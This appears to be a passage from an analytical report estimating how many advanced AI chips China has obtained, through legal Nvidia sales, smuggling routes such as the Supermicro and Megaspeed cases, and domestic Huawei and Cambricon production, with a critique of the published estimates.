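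None of these readings fits easily with 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would cost about $16 billion at $27,000 each. Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters or billed customers outside China, or it may still own some of the chips. Reuters' sources could also be wrong about the number. The public accounts don't show which explanation is right, or whether a chip that Nvidia has sold is on the mainland or in a Hong Kong warehouse.

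Nvidia's forecasts are also a weak guide to its sales in China. In August 2026 the company assumed it would earn no data-centre compute revenue from China that quarter, but it earned the $2.4 billion. Its November announcement that it had stopped shipping is therefore better evidence that sales have ended than its forecast from the same day.

The reported deliveries are the most useful figure for counting chips on the mainland. If "several" companies means between three and seven, they received 30,000 to 70,000 H200s, plus whatever small quantities arrived by indirect routes. That would raise legal imports from 460,000 H100e to between 490,000 and 530,000. Including the Hong Kong stockpile would bring the total above one million.

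A different Nvidia product could soon affect the chip count more. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful model that US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Epoch AI excludes professional graphics cards, so its count would probably omit these.

If Nvidia delivers the cards, outsiders may be able to tell from its revenue. Delivering the whole order over a year at list price would add nearly $9 billion a quarter. Nvidia's revenue outside its data-centre division was about $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so it would more than double if the cards were reported there. The increase would be much harder to notice among the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue.

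## Estimating smuggled chips

Nvidia's revenue includes the chips that smugglers later obtain, but its accounts record only the first buyer, often a company in Malaysia or Singapore. To estimate how many of these chips reached China, analysts start with either the smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered or the sellers who offer banned chips inside China. Epoch AI does both, using a diversion model for chips leaving lawful supply chains and a resale model for their sale to Chinese users. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two models should produce roughly the same total.

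### The documented cases

Epoch AI found twelve cases of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and news reports. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s in computing power. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of that computing power.

| Case | Chips | H100e | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment; prosecutors specify arrivals in China for about a fifth of the value |
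| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Gap between imports and an inventory; US criminal investigation |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | 10,000 | Fraud charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal, which indicates that the chips reached China |
| Eight others | about 17,000 | 16,500 | Criminal allegations and brokers' accounts to journalists |

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department accuses several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. If those servers held the same mix of chips as the rest, they contained about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. Prosecutors also say that most of the other servers went to China through brokers, because the front company could not store or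 use so many. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China, though it cautions that most of the allegations in its table remain unproven in court.

The evidence is weaker for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese game developer. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as missing. Some may have been in storage. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports that a US official who visited one of the company's Malaysian data centres found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Epoch AI allows that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

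US authorities have investigated Megaspeed since 2024, and the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department needed to show only a significant risk of diversion, so the listing doesn't establish that any chips reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with US rules. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips but has not said how many it owns. The article also reports that Malaysia's prime minister sees no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country. If the law firm accounted for every chip, 111,000 H100e would be removed from Epoch AI's table.

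The Information made a much larger allegation in November 2026, that a network around Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The figure may include chips that never entered China. Based on Mint's breakdown, the $7.5 billion appears to include all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports, and Nvidia found 86,000 of those chips at Megaspeed's own sites. Excluding those 86,000 would leave about 154,000, still three times Epoch AI's estimate.

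The Information also says that most of the chips were H100s and H200s, whereas Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s. If all 50,000 were H100s and H200s, they would equal 50,000 H100e instead of 111,000.

The Singapore cases may never show where the chips went. Prosecutors there have brought charges over 917 servers that Aperia International sold between May 2024 and February 2025, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server. But according to Outlook India, Singapore does not enforce US export controls. The charges are for false statements to suppliers about who would use the servers, so prosecutors could win without tracing any chips to China.

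More cases have become public since Epoch AI compiled its table in April 2026. In October, US prosecutors charged the owner of the computer supplier Earthmade with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore.

### From known cases to a total

The diversion model counts the chips in known cases and lowers that count because some allegations are doubtful. It then estimates the total by dividing the result by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that indictments or news reports have revealed.

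1. Take the middle of Epoch AI's range for each large case. Three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e is 106,000, and half of Megaspeed's 111,000 is 56,000. The other ten cases add about 30,000, for a total of 192,000.
2. Multiply by 80%, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports. This leaves about 150,000.
3. Divide by the detection rate. At Epoch AI's median of 25%, the total is 600,000 H100e.

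| Detection rate | Total if known cases come to 150,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 188,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, since varying it alone gives almost the same range.

Epoch AI gives its range for the rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are practically identical, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the chip estimate, where a 60% rate implies 250,000 H100e and an 80% rate implies 188,000. Epoch AI's published lower bound is closer to 188,000, but doubts about the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases could also have lowered it.

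Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud, and because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments.

Several differences suggest that the true rate is lower. Tax authorities can demand records from the people they suspect. The US agency that enforces export controls has only six officers covering East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law reportedly restricts its investigations in China, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Investigations are also slow. US officials held up Supermicro's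 shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so prosecutors may know of other undisclosed schemes from 2025.

Investigators may find a larger share of smuggled chips than of smuggling schemes, because big schemes attract more attention. Suppose there are 10 schemes of 10,000 chips each and 90 schemes of 500 each. If investigators uncover five large schemes and 20 small ones, they have found 25% of the schemes but 41% of the chips. A detection rate for tax evasion or fraud that is based on the number of offences would therefore be too low for chips.

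Dividing by an average detection rate also works badly when two cases dominate the evidence. Without the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the same calculation gives 96,000 H100e, less than a sixth of the result with them. Before those cases surfaced, an analyst would have had to assume a detection rate of about 4% to reach today's figure.

Smuggled shipments are easier to detect than to stop, and officials have stopped very little. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs has linked one suspected network to seizures worth just over $25 million. Two seizures account for almost all of that value. Together they included 102 servers, or about 800 chips at eight per server.

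### From sellers to a total

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells in a year, then divides by the share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers. Grunewald and Fist developed the first part of this calculation for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted it.

The evidence for the number of sellers is reasonable. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. Grunewald and Fist use a range of 38 to 150 sellers. Some sellers may have no real chips or run several shops, while others, especially the largest, may not advertise.

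Sales per seller are much less certain. Grunewald and Fist's range runs from 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. A suitable midpoint for ranges this wide is the geometric mean, which is proportionally as far from the low end as from the high end. This gives about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, for combined sales of 118,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers, so the total for 2024 is roughly 144,000 chips.

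The next table changes one input at a time to each end of its published range.

| Input changed | Range | Chips smuggled in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | 38–150 | 73,000–286,000 |
| Chips per seller | 204–12,000 | 19,000–1.1 million |
| Share passing through sellers | 96%–57% | 123,000–207,000 |

Sales per seller affect the estimate far more than the other inputs. Grunewald and Fist say the news reports they collected suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, which is the bottom of their range. They set the rest of the range higher because journalists had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those deals are a sensible reason to expect some very large sellers, but any total above about 20,000 chips then depends on how many such sellers there are.

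The width of the estimated range also depends on whether sellers' volumes rise and fall together. If each seller's volume varied independently, high and low volumes would largely cancel out across 75 sellers, and the range for the total would be fairly narrow. If every seller sold the same uncertain amount, nothing would cancel out. Epoch AI considers both extremes unrealistic, so its simulation gives each seller some individual variation and some that the whole market shares.

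For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because there was less reporting on that year. It also allowed much larger volumes from April to July, when the H20 was off the market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through a single seller called Gate of the Era. The resale model's total for 2024 and 2025 is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

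Grunewald and Fist also considered a second route, in which cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia order chips directly from server makers and send some of them to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. But they saw only a 20% chance that this route operated alongside the smaller sellers in 2024. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, the company closely fits their description. It imported 136,000 chips over about two years, and 37% of them are missing.

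These estimates are far above the same researchers' earlier forecast. In October 2023, they gave even odds that, if smugglers made a concerted effort, they would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Known cases at the time involved tens of chips. The researchers' later median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, eleven times the earlier figure.

### Why averaging the models narrows the range

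Epoch AI averages simulated totals from its two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e. The lower bound of the combined interval is 290,000, which is higher than either model's own lower bound.

Suppose each model gives equal chances to 200,000, 600,000 and 1.8 million. The average of one draw from each model is 200,000 only if both draws are 200,000, so the chance of that result falls from one in three to one in nine. The chance of 1.8 million falls by the same amount. The median rises from 600,000 to 1 million, which is the average of a low draw and a high one. Epoch AI acknowledges that its averaging narrows the interval and raises the median.

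Narrowing the interval is reasonable if the two models' errors are unrelated, since the models are then unlikely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. But the models overlap, and Epoch AI says it can't tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times report were also part of the Supermicro case.

A more cautious method would take half the draws from each model without averaging them. With curves fitted to the published intervals, this gives roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e. This range seems safer for checking a declaration because it doesn't assume the models' errors partly cancel.

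### Why the published estimates differ

Epoch AI converted the main estimates into both chips and H100e. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
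| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The medians are enough to trace the gap of 211,000 H100e between Epoch AI's total and ChinaTalk's, if the extra chips are converted to H100e using the other estimator's mix of chip models.

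| Source of the difference | Effect on the gap (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI counts more chips in 2024 | +25,000 |
| Epoch AI assumes fewer A100s in 2024 | +31,000 |
| Epoch AI counts more chips in 2025 | +92,000 |
| Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips in 2025 | +76,000 |
| ChinaTalk counts each chip from 2024 as one H100e | −37,000 |
| Medians do not add exactly | +24,000 |
| Total | 211,000 |

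The number of chips and the mix of models each explain about half of the gap. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist assume that about a third of smuggled chips were A100s, worth only 0.32 H100e each, while Epoch AI assumes about a sixth. ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would not bother with older models. The CNAS mix yields only 103,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk's assumption is closer to Epoch AI's view of what smugglers carried.

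Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's figures average 1.44 H100e per chip, which implies a Blackwell share of about 30%. The Financial Times found that B200s were widely available and the most sought-after model, which supports the higher share. The Information's account of the Megaspeed network, whose chips were mostly older, supports the lower one.

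ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is too narrow. Its upper bound is only about three times its lower bound, even though news of the Supermicro case alone raised the median by 30%. Epoch AI's upper bound is nearly seven times its lower bound, which is more realistic for inputs this uncertain.

None of the models covers 2026, and smuggling may have changed a lot since the years they cover. On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to or moved within Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to pause server shipments to the four Asian countries, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

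### Trade records, purchases and adverts

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on counting sellers or guessing a detection rate. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024–25 differ by $3.2 billion, which Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. If Chinese importers declared resale prices, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, the number would be 51,000 to 68,000.

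Smuggling could produce such a mismatch because the exporter has more reason than the importer to misdescribe the goods. Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, so the importer can declare them as servers. The exporter has to get them past Malaysian customs, and in both large Malaysian seizures the paperwork described the servers as ordinary electronics or components.

But the gap could have other causes. The two countries may differ in how they classify the same goods or treat goods in transit, and many servers contain no AI chips. Adding the 100,000 chips to the documented cases could also count some chips twice, because several of those schemes used Malaysia too.

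*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the American nonprofit C4ADS, identifies at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and many of the sales went through small regional resellers with no apparent authorisation from Nvidia.

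In a longer report that September, C4ADS (2026) also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in a day in March 2025. At about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips. With the 56 from the contracts, C4ADS has traced about 500, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median count.

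C4ADS acknowledges that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counts only chips that documents mention by name. But some of the purchases it lists may not involve smuggling. For example, the four A100s bought by a state institute may have come from stock imported before the 2022 ban.

Counting chips in online adverts gives larger but less reliable estimates. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites in 2024 and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips. Some listings were probably fake, and several brokers may have advertised the same chips. The researchers also think the biggest deals bypass such sites, so they treat the adverts mainly as evidence that a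 market exists.

Adverts are weak evidence of smuggling. In October 2026, for example, a Chinese reseller offered 80 servers containing 640 Blackwell chips, which it said were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. The research firm WireScreen found records of the reseller's earlier server shipments to Russia but could not confirm that any contained restricted Nvidia chips, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

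### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has repeatedly said it has no evidence of diversion. It told the Financial Times in 2025 that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because it services and supports only authorised ones (বং-সময় সংবাদ's *মার্কিন নিষেধাজ্ঞা সত্ত্বেও চীনে এনভিডিয়া এআই চিপস $ 1 বিলিয়ন বিক্রি হয়েছিল*). The Information later reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and then brought into China. Nvidia called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

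An estimate of zero diversion is no longer plausible. Besides the Hao Global plea deal, the evidence now includes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a unit it had delivered legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, The Rakyat Post reports. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

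Nvidia's failure to find evidence of smuggling is also unconvincing because smugglers prepare for its inspections. Grunewald and Fist describe a $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s, which a Chinese company placed through a Malaysian shell company. A broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that Nvidia's staff would find the chips there if they visited. The chips went to China some weeks later. Nvidia's count of 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites therefore doesn't prove that those chips stayed outside China.

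A sceptic could accept all of this and still reject a total of 660,000 H100e, because the cases with firm evidence of arrival in China involve a few thousand chips, and the larger totals depend on unproven allegations and an assumed detection rate.

The lack of servicing doesn't seem to deter buyers, though. In April 2026, Reuters reported that a server with eight B300s, a newer Blackwell model, sold for around $1 million on China's grey market. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much for chips they couldn't keep running.

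## Estimating chips made in China

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so analysts estimate how many of the main parts it can obtain, then work out how many chips it could make from them.

1. Count the logic dies. The Ascend 910B has one and the 910C has two. They come either from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, or from a stock that Huawei obtained from TSMC in Taiwan. For SMIC, an analyst multiplies the silicon wafers it processes for Huawei by the number of working dies on each wafer.
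2. Count the memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies on top of one another. With stacks of 16 gigabytes, a 910B needs four and a 910C needs eight.
3. See which part runs out first. Two million logic dies are enough for 1 million 910Cs, but 4 million HBM stacks are enough for only 500,000.
4. Subtract the chips that fail during packaging, when a factory joins the dies and memory into one device. If 80% work, 500,000 sets of parts become 400,000 finished chips.

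In this example, doubling the number of logic dies would not increase the number of finished chips. An analyst who tracked only SMIC's factories could estimate die production accurately and still be far off on chip production.

### Published estimates for Huawei

Epoch AI collected most of the published estimates, including those from the investment research firm Bernstein and the Chinese technology site 36Kr. The most detailed come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) sets out the supply of dies and memory behind its figures. The market-research firm IDC has also counted shipments for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

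| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 200,000 910Bs | |
| 36Kr | 400,000 910Bs | |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910Bs | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs |
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 910Bs and about 50,000 910Cs | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
| Bloomberg | | About 300,000 910Cs |
| US Commerce Department | | At most 200,000 Ascends |
| IDC | | About 812,000 |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |

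For 2024, the Financial Times figure is the outlier. For 2025, Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's totals are fairly close, at 700,000 and 805,000 chips, but SemiAnalysis counts a larger share of 910Cs. A 910C has more than twice the arithmetic speed of a 910B, so SemiAnalysis's total comes to about 554,000 H100e and Bernstein's to only 389,000. Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 800,000 is mostly based on SemiAnalysis's, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

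### The Commerce Department's 200,000

The lowest figure for 2025 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. He told Congress that June that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for the year would be "at or below 200,000". According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, a congressman had asked whether the number referred to Huawei or to all Chinese AI chips, and Kessler's answer was about Huawei. McGuire instead treats the figure as covering the whole of China.

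Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Taken literally, that can't be right, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT had shipped so little HBM by September 2025 that the count would have been close to zero. The department could have meant chips with Chinese logic dies and foreign memory, but then it expected SMIC to produce far less than SemiAnalysis did. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

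Kessler's use of the word "capacity" doesn't explain the gap by itself. A factory's output can't normally exceed its capacity, so a capacity of 200,000 makes an output of 805,000 harder to explain. The exception is a company that assembles chips from dies it already has, since those don't use up this year's capacity. It is also unclear how much to infer from the word, because Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the same testimony as a limit on the number of chips Huawei could make.

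Confusing dies with finished chips can change a figure by at most a factor of two, so it can't fully explain the fourfold gap. The confusion does affect other figures. According to MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including dies already in stock. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips.

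The most plausible explanation is that Kessler's figure left out the dies from TSMC, although no official has said so. The basis for US estimates also seems to have changed within months. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a Bloomberg report that the White House had considered estimates of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026, which would be at least a tenfold rise in a year. This looks like an estimate of logic dies that ignores memory supply, since Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM.

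Huawei almost certainly made more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. It earned about $7.5 billion from AI processors that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That works out to $37,500 per chip if it sold 200,000, well above the $27,000 price of Nvidia's much better H200, and about $9,300 per chip if it sold 805,000. We can't get a more precise count from revenue, because the total may include servers, and because Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres.

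Huawei's deployment of large systems also suggests higher output. In September 2026 the company said it had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each is a full CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's standard 384-chip system, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Some of those chips may have been made in 2026.

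IDC's Huawei figure of 812,000 may support SemiAnalysis's estimate less strongly than it appears to, because IDC seems to count more kinds of product. IDC counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, but legal H20s (about 400,000) and smuggled chips (280,000 on Epoch AI's median) account for less than a third. Most of the Nvidia cards must therefore be weaker models that the other estimates leave out, and IDC's Huawei figure may include weaker models too.

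DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* gives a lower figure. It forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, an increase of 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. Huawei would have had to ship almost 90% of those to reach 800,000. The best-documented estimate for Huawei is still 800,000, but 500,000 or 600,000 would not be surprising.

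Analysts also disagree about what other analysts have estimated. In December 2025 McGuire gave 800,000 Huawei chips as his "aggressive" scenario for that year and described it as "double the highest public estimates". SemiAnalysis had published a central estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but he appears to have put a forecast in the wrong year. SemiAnalysis gave a figure of 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, when its analysts expected Huawei to depend on Chinese memory.

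### The dies from TSMC

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained its TSMC dies in breach of US export controls, by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The wafers contained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, at a cost of about $170 each. The analyst Lennart Heim also estimates about 3 million dies, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

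These TSMC dies could account for every chip in SemiAnalysis's totals for 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, which together contain about 2 million dies. If 20% of chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have used 2.5 million dies, still fewer than TSMC supplied.

The physical evidence found so far is also consistent with McGuire's suggestion that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel, Nishball and Xie say that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained chips of both types by April 2025, and that every one contained TSMC dies. TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910C again that October, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. But the number of chips examined was presumably small, so SMIC may have made some of the others.

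An estimate that treated SMIC as Huawei's only supplier could therefore have missed up to 1.3 million chips, or about 750,000 H100e, even if its SMIC figure was correct. That is more than 80% of ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese chipmakers. Adding the 2.9 million TSMC dies to shipment estimates, however, counts chips twice, because those estimates already include chips made with TSMC dies. Readers of the House Select Committee's letter could also overcount, because it calls the dies "nearly three million chips", about twice the number of 910Cs that could be made from them.

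In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. After that, estimates depend on how many dies SMIC makes, and its wafer allocation and yields are both secret. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. For illustration, if Huawei received 7% of that capacity for Ascends and each wafer produced 30 working dies, SMIC would make 1.1 million dies a year. At 20%, it would make more than 3 million. Outsiders would have trouble telling these cases apart, although reports that the Chinese government is rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour make the higher share more believable.

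Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C according to its specifications. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC struggles to make the older chip's large dies. According to Epoch AI (2026), Huawei probably reduced each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres to get more working dies from each wafer, since larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. An analyst who applied the 910C's number of dies per wafer to the 950 would therefore underestimate production.

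### Memory as the limit

Huawei built up a stock of foreign memory too. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies acquired 13 million HBM stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. About 7 million of those arrived in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls on HBM, and the date companies had to comply. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

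Epoch AI's calculation of how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026 shows how the method works.

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stock before the controls | 13 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with 20% failing in packaging | 7.6 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

At the same failure rate, 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. This result depends heavily on Huawei's share, which is an assumption. A 70% share would leave enough stacks for 150,000 chips, and a 90% share would leave enough for 410,000.

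Smuggled memory adds to this. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung's distributor CoAsia sent HBM to a chip-design company, Faraday, which had it packaged with a cheap logic die so that it could legally enter China. Chinese companies could then remove the memory because the solder was weak. Epoch AI estimates the volume from CoAsia's and Faraday's monthly revenue, treating any revenue above the normal level as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

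Forecasts of the HBM supply for 2026 differ by more than a factor of three. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, while Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, used 7 million. The table converts both figures into 910Cs.

| HBM stacks | 910Cs if none fail | 910Cs at 70% yield | H100e at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250,000 | 175,000 | 135,000 |
| 7 million | 875,000 | 612,500 | 472,000 |

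The difference in memory changes the estimate by more than 430,000 chips. Packaging yield has a smaller effect but is easy to overlook. SemiAnalysis converted its 2 million stacks into 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is possible only if almost no chips fail during packaging.

The two forecasts may conflict less than they seem to. SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks include only new memory from CXMT, not old stock or smuggled memory. The chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make from all three sources in 2026 would need about 6 million stacks, so counting all three gives a number near Grunewald's.

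### Huawei's output in 2026

SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 as foreign memory ran out, unless smuggling made up the difference. In September 2026, Epoch AI instead estimated that output would nearly double, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. Those 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e, because the Ascend 950 counts as only about half an H100.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
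|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The increase comes mainly from the 950PR, which seems to use a type of memory similar to that in phones and laptops. Patel and colleagues had considered this option and dismissed it as too slow for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR to process the user's prompt, a stage of running a model that requires a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. Epoch AI does not expect more Chinese HBM than SemiAnalysis did, since the 240,000 950DTs would use only about 1.2 million stacks even if a fifth of them failed. HBM still limits the other Ascends, but a 2026 estimate based only on HBM would miss half of Huawei's chips.

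Epoch AI points out that the Wall Street Journal also reported an expected 1.5 million chips. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because the newspaper was reporting Huawei's expectations and half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's reported target for the 950PR. Tom's Hardware reports that full-scale shipments of that chip were not due until the second half of the year. If Huawei made half as many 950PRs as planned, its total output would be about 1.1 million chips, or 690,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total also requires about 3 million logic dies, nearly twice the 1.6 million that Bloomberg said Huawei was planning in 2025. Either Huawei has greatly expanded its plans since then, or one of the figures is wrong.

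Weak demand is unlikely to explain any shortfall. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted at its September 2026 conference that it could not make enough chips for its customers.

### Cambricon and the smaller makers

Chips from Cambricon, a Beijing designer that uses SMIC's factories, are far easier to count. The company is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, and its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold. Epoch AI uses the report's growth rates to calculate that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000.

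These numbers cover all of Cambricon's products, including small chips for use outside data centres. To exclude the small chips, Epoch AI assumes that all 25,000 chips made in 2024 were Siyuan 590s, the company's main AI chip, and that Cambricon sold them all that year. The other 14,000 or so chips sold would then be small chips, at an average price of about 470 yuan. At the same price, the small-chip revenue for 2025 represents about 7,200 chips, which leaves 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

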